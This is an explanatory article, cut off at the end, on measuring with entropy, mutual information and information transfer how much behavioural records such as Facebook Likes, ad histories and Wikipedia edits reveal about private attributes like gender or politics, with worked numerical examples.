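# Measuring how much behaviour reveals about private attributes: conditional entropy, mutual information and information transfer over time

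## Inferring private attributes from behaviour

People leave records of what they do, such as the pages they edit, the links they click, and the size and timing of the data their browsers exchange with websites. Few of these records state anything private, but many are statistically associated with facts the person never disclosed, such as gender, religion or political party, so whoever holds the records can use them to guess those facts. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, can measure how much the records reveal. Its main quantities here are entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information. They apply to a single batch of records and, with a small extension, to records that accumulate over years. Privacy researchers more often report how well a trained program guesses, and the two kinds of measure do not always agree.

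An observer tries to infer a private attribute, Y, which is a fact about a person, from a behavioural feature, X. The feature is a measured piece of behaviour, such as the number of edits the person made in a quarter. The observer sees this person's X but not their Y. From other people, the observer knows how X and Y tend to go together, and so can form a belief about this person's Y. This belief is a probability distribution, which lists the values Y might have and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one.

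Suppose that 28 of every 100 members of a website belong to some group, and that half of the group's members post after midnight, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Among 100 members, 14 from the group and 18 others post after midnight. An observer who knows only that someone is a member should give a probability of 0.28 that the person belongs to the group. If the observer sees the person post at one in the morning, the probability should rise to 14 out of 32, or about 0.44. If the observer learns that the person never posts after midnight, it should fall to 14 out of 68, or about 0.21. Both updates follow Bayes' rule. Wagner and Eckhoff (2018), in *Technical Privacy Metrics*, a survey of more than eighty ways to measure privacy, use the standard terms "prior distribution" for the belief before the evidence and "posterior distribution" for the belief after it. They also include the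 true outcome, which the observer doesn't know but which anyone checking the accuracy of the observer's estimates needs.

### From Facebook Likes to advertisements

The best-known demonstration that harmless-looking records can reveal private attributes is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The study used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, an average of about 170 each. A Like was a public click of approval for a page, band, film or brand. The researchers made a table of people against Likes, with a 1 wherever a person had liked something, and condensed its 55,814 columns into at most 100 summary dimensions. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict each trait from those dimensions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.95 for telling African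 Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for sexual orientation among men, 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans, and 0.60 for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

Individual Likes were often weak clues, and some had no obvious connection to the attribute they predicted. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model had to rely on popular and only mildly informative Likes, such as "Britney Spears". Avoiding every explicitly revealing page would therefore have given a person little extra privacy. Kosinski and colleagues also varied how many Likes the model could see, using 500 users who had at least 300 each. Predictions from one randomly chosen Like were better than chance, and each additional Like improved them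 less than the one before.

In 2013 the observer needed thousands of people whose traits were already known to learn how X and Y go together. That requirement has weakened because large language models have already learned many such associations from their training text. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave an off-the-shelf model descriptions of the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians (about 435,000 showings in all) and asked it for each person's gender, age, income, education, employment and party. The users had not written or clicked anything for this purpose. Given a short prompt about Australian society, the model got gender right for 76% of them. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two widely used models could identify the political alignment of people on Debate.org and Reddit, even from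 discussions that were not explicitly political.

### Inferring an attribute and identifying a person

Inferring a private attribute is separate from identifying the person, and does not require it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection authorities, define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A name can do this, and so can a combination of ordinary facts. On a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, there may be only one person in a black suit with a dog. An observer can know a colleague's name and still have to guess the colleague's religion, or can be fairly sure that an unnamed account belongs to a Muslim without knowing whose it is.

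Search data can identify people directly, even after anonymisation. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, and *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) tested the planned anonymisation on six months of queries from Spain. The researchers looked for queries that people had made about themselves. The fifteen highest-ranked queries all contained a full name, and the researchers traced five to a specific individual. They also found private facts alongside the names, including one woman's history of mistreatment. An observer can read such attributes from the record with near certainty, whereas in the Likes study the attribute did not appear in the data and the observer could only estimate its probability.

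Sources disagree on how separate identifying a person is from inferring their attributes. The EDPB's draft guidelines test anonymity by three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, explains the last as meaning that nobody can make a "specific and meaningful inference" about the person from the data. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that the older European versions of the first two criteria largely reduce to the third, since isolating someone's record does harm mainly by letting an attacker learn more attributes from it. Wagner and Eckhoff treat identities and properties as separate targets but concede that the boundary can blur.

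A more radical objection is that this kind of inference does not violate privacy at all. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, which defended the US census's use of differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise so that no one person's answers noticeably change the published figures. Critics had shown that they could still use the protected data to predict people's ethnicity from surname and address. Bun and colleagues replied with the example of a smoker, Mr. S. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that his risk is raised. They argued that the studies did not invade his privacy by making this inference possible, and that to conclude otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack."

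This argument convincingly defends the people in the studies, since the pattern would be the same without any one of them. It is a weaker answer to the person whose attributes are inferred. Kosinski and colleagues cite an American retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping and sent them suitable offers. They point out that vouchers for prenatal vitamins could lead a family to punish an unmarried woman. No patient in a medical study wronged her, but she still has a complaint. Information theory measures how much X narrows down Y, which both sides need to know, but it does not settle who is right.

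### Base rates and entropy

An observer can guess some attributes well from the base rate alone, without seeing any behaviour. The base rate is the share of the population that has a given value of the attribute. In the Likes study, 4.3% of the men whose profiles gave an orientation counted as homosexual, so an observer who saw no Likes and always answered "heterosexual" would have been right about 95.7% of them. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) argues that a test for leakage should measure the signal that the exposed data add beyond what can be predicted from population frequencies.

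A model's gain over a baseline depends on whose frequencies the baseline uses. Chen and colleagues compared their model with a rule that always names the most common value in the Australian census. For employment, the rule scored 56.7% and the model 62.5%, a modest gain. For gender, the rule scored 36.5% and the model 76%, a gain of about 40 percentage points. But the rule named the same gender for everyone, so the other gender made up 63.5% of the volunteers. Always naming that gender would have scored 63.5%, and the model's gain over this baseline is only about 13 points.

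Entropy turns a set of base rates into a single figure for the uncertainty an observer starts with. It builds on surprise. If a value has probability p, the surprise on learning that it is the true one is log₂(1/p): nothing for a certainty, 1 for an even chance, 2 for a chance of one in four. The entropy H(Y) is the average surprise, in which each value counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

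H(Y) = Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y))

For a binary attribute that splits the population evenly, both values have a surprise of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so H(Y) is 1 bit. On the website, 28% belong to the group and 72% do not. Membership has a surprise of log₂(1/0.28), or 1.837 bits, and non-membership has a surprise of log₂(1/0.72), or 0.474 bits. H(Y) is therefore the weighted average, 0.28 × 1.837 + 0.72 × 0.474 = 0.855 bits. The observer starts with less uncertainty than in the even case because always guessing "non-member" would be right 72% of the time.

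A bit in this sense is the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, or in one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. It is related to the binary digit in a computer, because the uncertainty in data limits how far the data can be compressed. The obvious way to store whether each of 1,000 members belongs to the group uses 1,000 binary digits. A good compression scheme could exploit the uneven split and use about 855 on average, but no scheme could use fewer.

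An attribute with more than two values can have an entropy above 1 bit. The maximum for k values is log₂ k, which is reached when all of them are equally common. Four equally common age brackets would have an entropy of 2 bits, while four brackets holding 37%, 40%, 17.5% and 5.5% of people have about 1.73. The 4.3% base rate from the Likes study gives an entropy of only about 0.26 bits. Entropy is the most that behaviour can reveal on average, because a record cannot remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. This average can greatly understate what disclosure reveals about an individual. Learning that a man is one of the 4.3% carries a surprise of more than 4.5 bits, but the average is low because there was little to find out about most of the other men.

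Some authors and much software use the natural logarithm instead of log₂, which gives results in nats rather than bits. One bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. The 72/28 split has an entropy of 0.855 bits, or 0.593 nats. Readers comparing figures from two studies need to check which unit each one uses.

### Scoring a guess

A classifier takes a person's X and returns a guess about Y. Most classifiers first compute a score or a probability for each possible value of Y, then apply a threshold to turn it into a guess. Researchers usually fit the classifier to one group of people and test it on another, knowing Y for both groups. Kosinski and colleagues, for example, divided their sample into ten parts and predicted Y for each part with a model fitted to the other nine.

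Accuracy is the share of people for whom the guess is right. Precision and recall look at one value of Y at a time. If the value is "woman", precision is the share of people classified as women who are women, and recall is the share of women who are classified as women. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports both for a language model that guessed the gender of 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model worked from their chat histories, after the removal of every message in which a filter detected an explicit statement about who the user was. It identified half of the 360 women, a recall of 0.50, largely because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. About three in four of its "woman" guesses were right, a precision of 0.76. For the 697 men, recall was 0.89 and precision 0.79.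 The model was therefore right about roughly 800 of the 1,057 people, an accuracy of 76%. Guessing "man" every time would have scored 66%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random member of a class than to a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The figures from the Likes study above are all AUCs, although its summary describes them as percentages of "cases". The 0.88 for sexual orientation means that, given one man labelled gay and one labelled heterosexual, the model would give the man labelled gay the higher score 88% of the time. The model would not necessarily label 88% of the men in a list correctly.

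Log loss scores the predicted probabilities themselves. If a predictor gave probability q to a person's true answer, the loss for that person is log₂(1/q) bits, and the log loss is the average over all people. The loss is 0.15 bits when q is 0.9, 1 bit when q is 0.5 and 3.3 bits when q is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The formula is the same as the one for surprise, but with the predictor's probabilities in place of the true ones. A predictor that ignores behaviour and assigns the base rates to everybody therefore has a log loss equal to the entropy, which is 0.855 bits on the website with the 72/28 split.

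All of these grade a particular guesser, and what a good grade can hide is a subject of its own. The information measures concern the relation between X and Y itself. Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Privacy Loss in Wikipedia*, who followed the encyclopedia's editors over thirteen years, used them alongside a classifier, because records that accumulate raise questions about when the leakage happens as well as how large it is. Write X_t for behaviour in period t, and X_1:t for behaviour in all periods up to and including t. There are then three things to ask:

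1. How much uncertainty about Y is left once the observer has seen the behaviour? The answer is the conditional entropy, H(Y|X).
2. How much does one period's behaviour reveal when taken alone? This is the instantaneous mutual information, I(Y;X_t).
3. How much does a new period add to what the earlier ones had already revealed? This is the information transfer, I(Y;X_t|X_1:t-1).

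## Conditional entropy and mutual information for a single feature

Suppose that 72% of a website's members are men, and that a feature X divides the members into two equal halves, such as those who made many edits last quarter (half a) and those who made few (half b). Men make up 84% of half a and 60% of half b. Of every 100 members:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a | 42 | 8 | 50 |
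| Half b | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Everyone | 72 | 28 | 100 |

An observer who has seen no behaviour faces a 72/28 split, whose entropy H(Y) is 0.855 bits. If the observer learns that someone is in half a, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy falls to 0.634 bits. For someone in half b they become 0.60 and 0.40, which is nearer to an even split, and the entropy is 0.971 bits. The conditional entropy is the average of these two figures, in which each half counts in proportion to its share of the people:

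H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) · H(Y|X=x)

Here H(Y|X=x) is the entropy of Y among people whose feature has the value x. In the example, H(Y|X) = 0.5 × 0.634 + 0.5 × 0.971 = 0.803 bits. The mutual information is the difference between the starting uncertainty and this remainder:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

With more decimals, that is 0.85545 − 0.80263 = 0.05282, or about 0.053 bits. The feature removes only about a sixteenth of the uncertainty, even though the share of men differs by 24 percentage points between the two halves.

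The subtraction follows the general principle that leakage is the uncertainty before an observation minus the uncertainty after it. In *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, Alvim (2011) applies this principle to computer systems that handle secrets. The definition of leakage depends on how uncertainty is defined. With Shannon's entropy, leakage is mutual information, which *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* (2025) still treats as the classical information-theoretic measure of privacy leakage.

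### Gains and losses person by person

A second formula gives the same number and shows where it comes from:

I(Y;X) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂( p(y|x) / p(y) )

The sum runs over the four cells of the table. For each cell, the logarithm compares the probability the observer gives to the person's true gender before and after seeing X. It is positive if seeing X raised that probability and negative if it lowered it.

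| | Share of people | Probability of the true answer, before | After | Gain per person (bits) | Contribution to I(Y;X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in half a | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.84 | +0.222 | +0.0934 |
| Women in half a | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.807 | −0.0646 |
| Men in half b | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.263 | −0.0789 |
| Women in half b | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 | +0.515 | +0.1029 |

The contributions add up to 0.0528 bits. For 38 of every 100 people, seeing the feature leads the observer to assign a lower probability to their true attribute. Women in half *a* are somewhat harder to identify as women because they behave like most of the men. For each woman in half *b*, the feature reveals more than 0.5 bits, about ten times the average.

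The ratio in the formula also equals p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)), which stays the same if X and Y change places. Someone who knew a member's gender would therefore have 0.053 bits less uncertainty about which half the member was in. Mutual information measures only association, so a positive value does not show that being a man or a woman causes anyone to edit more or less.

### The drop in log loss

Mutual information can be interpreted as the improvement in an observer's predictions of Y after seeing the behaviour X. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, Calmon and Fawaz (2012) considered an observer who assigns a probability to each value of Y and incurs a loss that depends on the true value. The observer chooses the probabilities that minimise the expected loss, once before seeing X and again afterwards. Calmon and Fawaz defined the privacy threat as the average reduction in loss between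 the two. Their definition allows any loss function, and under log loss the reduction is exactly I(Y;X).

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) gives a short proof that an observer minimises expected log loss by stating the true probabilities. If the true probabilities are p and the observer states q, the expected loss is H(p) + D(p‖q). The relative entropy, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log₂(p(y)/q(y)), is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the smallest expected loss is the entropy H(p). In the example, the smallest expected loss is H(Y) = 0.855 bits per person before the observer sees X and H(Y|X) = 0.803 bits afterwards.

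The result assumes that the observer knows the true probabilities, including the 84% and 60%. Calmon and Fawaz describe this as the worst case for statistical background knowledge, and they also put no limit on the observer's computing power. Real observers have to estimate the probabilities and can get them wrong. An observer who put the male share at 95% in half a and 50% in half b would have a log loss of 0.877 bits, which is worse than ignoring the feature. Mutual information is therefore the most that an observer can gain from X, and some observers will gain nothing.

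*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to choose log loss over other penalties when measuring how much X helps to predict Y. It imposes one condition, which is in effect that recoding Y without losing any of its relation to X must not raise the measured benefit. Suppose that Y has three values, and that people with the first behave exactly like people with the second. Behaviour cannot separate those two values, so merging them should not make X look more useful. If Y has three or more values, mutual information is the only measure based on a prediction penalty that meets the condition, apart from a constant factor such as the choice between bits and nats.

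The argument fails for a binary attribute, because many other measures also meet the condition. One is the drop in mean squared error. In the example, this error falls from 0.2016 to 0.1872, or by 7.1%, while log loss falls by 6.2%. Choosing mutual information for gender coded as two values therefore needs another reason, such as wanting to penalise confident mistakes heavily.

Makhdoumi and colleagues offer a different defence of log loss that also covers binary attributes. They proved that for any loss function whose values never exceed L in size, the observer's average gain is at most 2√2 · L · √I(Y;X), with the information in nats. Reducing mutual information towards zero therefore limits what an observer can gain by any bounded measure, including the error rate. The bound is loose, however. For the 0.053 bits of the example, it allows the error rate to fall by up to 54 percentage points,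 although an observer who always guesses "man" is wrong only 28% of the time. Guaranteeing a fall of no more than one point would require mutual information below about 0.00002 bits.

### Properties

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if X and Y are independent, meaning that the probabilities for Y are the same whatever the value of X. Both facts follow from the proof about log loss, since I(Y;X) is the average relative entropy between the observer's beliefs after and before seeing X. When it is zero, no inference method can predict Y from X better than a guess made without X. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) calls this case "perfect privacy". By contrast, a feature can have zero linear correlation with an attribute and still reveal it.

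Mutual information cannot exceed H(Y) or, by symmetry, H(X). A yes-or-no feature therefore reveals at most 1 bit on average, even about an attribute with dozens of values.

Processing X never increases the information it holds about Y. *On Experiments* (2025) derives this rule, the data processing inequality, from a more general theorem about comparing sources of evidence. Suppose that halves a and b came from merging four quarters of the members, ordered by number of edits, in which 90%, 78%, 66% and 54% were men. Knowing a member's quarter reveals 0.068 bits about gender, while knowing only the half reveals 0.053. A website that rounds its records before publishing them may therefore reduce the leakage but cannot increase it, and an observer cannot extract more by computing statistics from the same records. The rule holds only if the processing uses nothing but X and perhaps random noise,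 because combining X with a second set of records can reveal more.

Mutual information also depends on the population. In the example, 58% of men and 29% of women are in half a. If these percentages stayed the same on a website with equal numbers of men and women, the feature would reveal 0.066 bits instead of 0.053. Differential privacy, by contrast, is a guarantee about the release method that holds for any distribution of the data. Neither kind of protection replaces the other. Calmon and Fawaz showed that a differentially private release does not in general put any limit on mutual information.

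### An average that single observations can exceed

Because I(Y;X) is never negative, H(Y|X) is never greater than H(Y). But H(Y|X) is an average over all the values X could have taken, so observing a particular value can make the observer more uncertain about Y. In half b, for example, the entropy rises from 0.855 to 0.971 bits. The entropy falls by more in half a, so the average still goes down.

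Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007), in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?*, found this confusion in research on anonymous communication, where earlier work had claimed that an attacker who combines two sources of information must become less uncertain. In their counterexample, a user called Alice sends a message through a mix, a relay that holds messages for a random time so that an eavesdropper cannot match incoming messages to outgoing ones. The attacker knows from Alice's past behaviour that she writes to B, C, D, E and F with probabilities 0.04, 0.06, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The entropy of this profile is 1.78 bits.

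The attacker then watches the mix. The mix has a chance of 1/2 of forwarding Alice's message first, 1/4 of forwarding it second, 1/8 third, and so on, which alone leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. The first five messages go to B, C, D, E and F, in that order. Judged by timing alone, B, whom Alice rarely writes to, is the most likely of the five recipients, and F, her most frequent contact, is the least likely. To combine the two sources, the attacker multiplies each recipient's two probabilities and rescales the products to add up to one. The results are about 0.25, 0.18, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.19. This is nearly an even split, with an entropy of 2.3 bits, so the attacker is more uncertain with both sources than with either alone.

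This is consistent with Shannon because the attacker's uncertainty about the recipient, averaged over every sequence the mix might have produced, would be no higher than the profile's 1.78 bits. Diaz and colleagues distinguish the entropy of a conditional distribution, which measures the attacker's uncertainty after one particular observation, from the conditional entropy, which averages that uncertainty over all possible observations. Only the conditional entropy is guaranteed not to exceed H(Y).

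An observation that raises uncertainty can still be useful to the observer. Someone who kept applying the 72/28 base rates to half b would have a log loss of 1.019 bits there, because women are more common in that half than the base rates suggest. Switching to 60/40 lowers the loss to 0.971 bits, so the observer predicts better despite being less sure. For the women in half b this is a loss of privacy, although a measure of uncertainty alone would record it as a gain. Wagner and Eckhoff similarly criticise entropy for describing how certain an observer is but not how correct. Some measures avoid averaging over observations. *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011) and *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) assess each observation separately, while other measures consider only the worst case.

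### Comparing attributes

The same 0.053 bits can be a small part of one attribute's uncertainty and a large part of another's. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the starting uncertainty that the feature removes:

I(Y;X) / H(Y)

For gender in the example, the ratio is 6.2%. If Y were one of four equally common age brackets, with an entropy of 2 bits, 0.053 bits would be 2.6% of it. For an attribute that only 4.3% of people have, with an entropy of about 0.26 bits, the same 0.053 bits would be about 21%. The ratio also makes populations easier to compare, although not perfectly. On the website with equal numbers of men and women, identical behaviour gives a ratio of 6.6% instead of 6.2%.

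The literature has no single convention for the ratio. Wagner and Eckhoff list "normalized mutual information" as 1 − I(Y;X)/H(Y), so a higher figure means more privacy. This equals H(Y|X)/H(Y), which is about 94% in the example. Their survey also includes a "conditional privacy loss", 1 − 2^(−I(Y;X)), which treats 2^H(Y) as the effective number of values the observer is choosing among. In the example, that number falls from 1.81 to 1.74, a loss of 3.6%. Papers could therefore correctly report the same feature as 6.2%, 94% or 3.6%, depending on the measure they use.

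A high percentage can also exaggerate the leakage of a rare attribute, because the denominator is small. The 21% in the example is only 0.053 bits per person, so it makes sense to report both the percentage and the number of bits.

### What the observer already knows

I(Y;X) describes an observer who starts from the base rates, but real observers often know more, such as a person's name, country or job. If Z stands for this prior knowledge, the conditional mutual information is what X adds to it:

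I(Y;X|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditional mutual information given Z is the drop in log loss for an observer who already has Z. The uniqueness result of Jiao and colleagues extends to this case for attributes with three or more values.

Suppose the observer knows the occupations of the website's members. Of all members, 55% work in a field where 90% are men, and the rest work in a field where 50% are men. Members in the first field make up 85% of half a and 25% of half b, which gives the 84% and 60% of men in the first table. Suppose also that, within each field, men and women are equally likely to be in half a. Occupation alone reveals 0.148 bits about gender. The feature reveals 0.053 bits to someone who doesn't know members' occupations, but nothing more to this observer, because occupation accounts for all of its association with gender.

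Prior knowledge can also make a feature more revealing. Suppose every woman on the website posts on weekday mornings or weekend evenings, with equal probability, and every man posts on weekday evenings or weekend mornings, also with equal probability. Half of the women and half of the men post in the morning, so the time of day alone reveals nothing about gender. An observer who knows whether the post appeared on a weekday can determine the person's gender from the time of day, gaining the full 0.855 bits. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this "synergy" and illustrates it with the exclusive-or function, whose output depends on both inputs but is correlated with neither.

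A figure for leakage is therefore incomplete without a description of what the observer already knew. A small I(Y;X) may be reassuring about strangers who see only X, but it does not limit what X reveals to an employer or an advertising network that has other data about the same people.

### Ranking features

Researchers can find which features reveal the most about an attribute by ranking them from the lowest H(Y|X) to the highest. Ranking them from the highest I(Y;X) to the lowest gives the same order, because H(Y) is the same for every feature when the attribute and population are fixed. Rizoiu and colleagues ranked their measures of Wikipedia editing this way, with gender as Y and each type of edit taken separately over the whole period. Edits to the articles themselves ranked first. Edits on themes such as Life, Society, Nature and Culture followed with very similar scores.

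Edits to user pages, which resemble social network profiles, ranked lower than the researchers had expected. These pages received 35% of women's edits and less than 25% of men's, one of the clearest differences between the two groups. But a few very active people can produce a difference in totals even if most members of the two groups behave alike. Conditional entropy depends on how the feature is distributed across everyone, so it can rank features differently from a comparison of totals.

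Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, recommend ranking as a first step because it takes little computation, with only one score per feature. It suits finding every feature that is relevant by itself. They warn that picking the top-ranked features is usually a poor way to choose a set for prediction, particularly if the features are redundant. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) attributes this weakness to ignoring the relations between features.

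The scores of two features do not determine how much they reveal together. Suppose each feature splits the members as X does, with 84% men in one half and 60% in the other, so that each reveals 0.053 bits. The pair still reveals only 0.053 bits if one feature is a copy of the other, but it reveals 0.102 bits if they vary independently among men and independently among women. Some features in the Wikipedia ranking overlap, because an edit to an article about nature counts as both an article edit and a Nature edit. A website that deleted only its top-ranked feature might therefore reduce the total leakage very little.

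A feature at the bottom of the list reveals little on its own, but it may still be unsafe to publish alongside others. On the website where men and women post at opposite times, the time of day and the type of day would tie for last place with zero bits each, although together they determine gender. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) shows that any procedure that keeps only the features with the highest individual scores will tend to discard such pairs before testing them jointly.

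## Information transfer: what each new period adds

A website can sort its members into a busy half and a quiet half every quarter. The observer then has features X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on for an unchanging attribute Y. How much quarter t reveals about Y depends on which other quarters the observer has already seen.

An advertiser who buys the records of quarter t and nothing else gains the instantaneous mutual information, I(Y;X_t). This is ordinary mutual information, with one period's behaviour as the feature. The website's operator, who has every record since the member joined, gains the information transfer, I(Y;X_t|X_1:t-1). This is the difference between two conditional entropies:

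H(Y|X_1:t-1) − H(Y|X_1:t)

Information transfer is the uncertainty that remained after the earlier quarters minus the uncertainty that remains after quarter t as well. It is therefore a conditional mutual information in which the prior knowledge, Z, is the person's own past behaviour, and it cannot be negative. In the first quarter there is no history, so information transfer equals mutual information.

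The word "instantaneous" may mean different things in different papers. *Online Context-aware Data Release with Sequence Information Privacy* (2023) uses "instantaneous information leakage" for what one time step adds to the observer's earlier beliefs. This is closer to the information transfer than to I(Y;X_t).

### Adding up the periods

The transfers for the first three quarters are:

I(Y;X_1) = H(Y) − H(Y|X_1)

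I(Y;X_2|X_1) = H(Y|X_1) − H(Y|X_1:2)

I(Y;X_3|X_1:2) = H(Y|X_1:2) − H(Y|X_1:3)

Each line ends with the entropy that begins the next. When the three lines are added, everything cancels except H(Y) − H(Y|X_1:3), which is the information in all three quarters together. The same cancellation works for any number of periods, T:

I(Y;X_1:T) = Σ I(Y;X_t|X_1:t-1)

The chain rule for information divides the total leakage into one amount per period and counts nothing twice. *ICT 2 algebra*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Liège, lists the rule among the basic properties of mutual information.

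The transfers add up to at most H(Y), so they cannot stay large forever. On the website with the 72/28 split, H(Y) is 0.855 bits, so at most 85 quarters could each add 0.01 bits or more about gender. The sum of instantaneous information has no such limit, because each quarter's value can include the same evidence. If each of 100 quarters reveals 0.053 bits when taken alone, the instantaneous values add up to 5.3 bits, more than six times H(Y).

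The order of the periods affects the individual terms but not their sum. If two quarters hold the same evidence, all the information from that evidence counts towards the quarter that the observer reads first.

### How two quarters combine

Suppose every member stays in the same half in both quarters. Quarter 2 alone still reveals 0.053 bits about gender, but its transfer is zero because it is a copy of quarter 1.

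A record with low transfer can still be harmful, because transfer measures only what the record adds for observers who kept the earlier ones. If the website deleted quarter 1, the copy in quarter 2 would still reveal everything the original did, even though its transfer is zero.

Now suppose that members land in a half afresh each quarter. Men land in half a with a probability of 58.3% and women with a probability of 28.6%, wherever they were before. Among people of the same gender, one quarter then says nothing about the other, so the quarters are independent given Y. Of every 100 members:

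| Halves in the two quarters | Men | Women | Total | Share of men | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a both times | 24.5 | 2.3 | 26.8 | 91.5% | 0.421 |
| a once, b once | 35.0 | 11.4 | 46.4 | 75.4% | 0.805 |
| b both times | 12.5 | 14.3 | 26.8 | 46.7% | 0.997 |

The average of the three entropies, weighted by the number of people in each row, is H(Y|X_1:2) = 0.75349 bits. The remaining uncertainty after one quarter was 0.80263 bits, so quarter 2 adds about 0.049 bits, slightly less than the 0.053 bits it provides alone. Someone who was in half a in quarter 1 is more likely to be a man, and therefore somewhat more likely to be in half a again, so part of the new evidence was predictable. A third quarter of the same kind would add 0.046 bits, and each later one a little less than the one before.

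Real habits usually lie between these two cases. If 80% of members, regardless of gender, kept their half and the other 20% were assigned a half anew, quarter 2 alone would again reveal 0.053 bits but would add only 0.006 bits to what quarter 1 revealed. Persistent habits can therefore keep the instantaneous measure steady while the transfer drops quickly, as Rizoiu and colleagues observed among Wikipedia's editors.

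Two quarters together can also reveal what neither reveals alone, as the time of day and the type of day did for gender. Suppose half of a website's members work rotating shifts, and Y is whether a given member does. In each quarter, every member posts either mainly by day or mainly by night. Members on rotating shifts switch after quarter 1, and the others don't. In both groups, half of the members post mainly by day in quarter 1.

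Half of each group posts by day in each quarter, so the instantaneous information is zero in both. An observer who has both quarters can see who changed, so the transfer in quarter 2 is one bit. If day is 0 and night is 1, Y is the exclusive-or of the two quarters' values, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| | Quarter 2 alone (bits) | Added by quarter 2 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
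| Everyone keeps the same half | 0.053 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 80% keep the same half | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| Independent given gender | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.102 |
| Exclusive-or (rotating shifts) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking each quarter separately before publication would miss the leakage about shift work, so a privacy limit for data that accumulate has to apply to the whole history. *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against Inference in Time-Series Data Sharing* (2022) limits the mutual information between a fixed secret and everything the observer has seen so far, with a penalty for each time step. *Online Context-aware Data Release with Sequence Information Privacy* uses its own measure of leakage and proves that if each step adds no more than a set amount, the whole sequence leaks no more than the sum of those amounts.

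### Where the picture of overlapping circles fails

Rizoiu and colleagues illustrate information transfer with a Venn diagram in which one circle represents the uncertainty in Y and others represent X_1, X_2 and X_3. The overlap between X_3 and Y is what period 3 reveals about Y on its own. The transfer is the part of that overlap outside X_1 and X_2, which they describe as I(Y;X_3) minus what the earlier periods had already covered.

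The picture works for copied quarters and for quarters that are independent given Y. But it implies that the transfer can never exceed the instantaneous information, since part of an overlap cannot be larger than the whole. In the rotating-shifts example, the transfer is 1 bit even though I(Y;X_2) = 0. The overlap between Y and X_2 would therefore need a total area of 0, with an area of 1 outside X_1. That would leave an area of −1 inside all three circles, but an area cannot be negative.

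The value of that central region is the co-information, or interaction information:

I(Y;X_2) − I(Y;X_2|X_1)

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, noted that the negative values of interaction information had discouraged researchers from using it, because it is unclear what it would mean for one variable to provide negative information about another.

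The chain rule shows when the transfer is larger than the instantaneous information. The information that X_t has about Y and the past together can be expanded in two ways, with either Y or the past taken first:

I(X_t;Y) + I(X_t;X_1:t-1|Y) = I(X_t;X_1:t-1) + I(X_t;Y|X_1:t-1)

Rearranging gives:

I(Y;X_t|X_1:t-1) = I(Y;X_t) − I(X_t;X_1:t-1) + I(X_t;X_1:t-1|Y)

The transfer equals what the new period reveals alone, minus how well past behaviour predicts new behaviour in the whole population, plus how well it does so among people with the same Y. When the quarters are independent given gender, the last term is zero and the subtracted term is 0.004 bits, which reduces 0.053 bits to 0.049. With rotating shifts, a member's hours in quarter 1 don't help predict their hours in quarter 2 across the whole population, but within either group they determine them exactly, so the last term is 1 bit. The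 circles can show the subtraction but can't show the addition.

### Redundancy and synergy

Williams and Beer proposed splitting the information from two sources into parts with separate meanings. Redundancy is what either source provides without the other. Unique information is available from one source but not from the other. Synergy is available only from both together. In their scheme, known as partial information decomposition, the two measures for quarter 2 become:

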